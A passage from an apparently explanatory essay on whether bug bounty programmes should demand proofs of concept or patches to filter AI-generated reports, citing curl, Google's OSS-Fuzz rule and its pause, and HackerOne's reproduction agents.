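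Requiring proof is the fairest remedy because it screens reports by their content rather than by who submitted them. GitHub advises newcomers to prepare a working proof of concept before submitting, and curl's maintainers need a reproducer anyway to build a test for the fix. But a reproducer can show that a program misbehaves without showing that an attacker could gain anything from it. The 45 findings in curl's November scan came with reproducers, yet the maintainers initially confirmed only five as vulnerabilities.

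Google had already tried this remedy in March, when it began asking for stronger evidence in certain tiers of its open-source programme, either a reproduction in its OSS-Fuzz testing system or a patch that the project had accepted, according to Briefly's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*. Seven months later, it paused the programme. The rule did not reduce the number of reports enough, but it covered only some of them, so the pause doesn't show that requiring proof is useless.

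Requiring testers to prove serious harm can also tempt them to go too far on a live service, for example by opening a customer's record when evidence of access would have been enough. Programmes can avoid this by offering test accounts with invented data. Newcomers may struggle to meet this requirement because the models open to individuals may refuse to write the exploit that a programme asks to see.

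Requiring a patch would exclude the most people. An outsider usually can't patch a commercial service without its source code, and even in open-source projects, finding a flaw and repairing it take different skills. Google's alternative, an accepted patch, also makes newcomers wait for an overworked maintainer's review. Curl's approach is better. Stenberg asks for a patch because one that is 80% right still saves time. CyberMaterial reports that Google now gives extra weight to suggested patches, which likewise rewards the effort without requiring it.

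HackerOne is developing agents that reproduce reported flaws. If the agents become reliable, a programme could run a newcomer's proof in a sealed test environment before anyone looks at the newcomer's reputation. People would then spend less time on reports whose proofs fail, but they would still have to decide whether a reproduced flaw is a security problem or just a bug.
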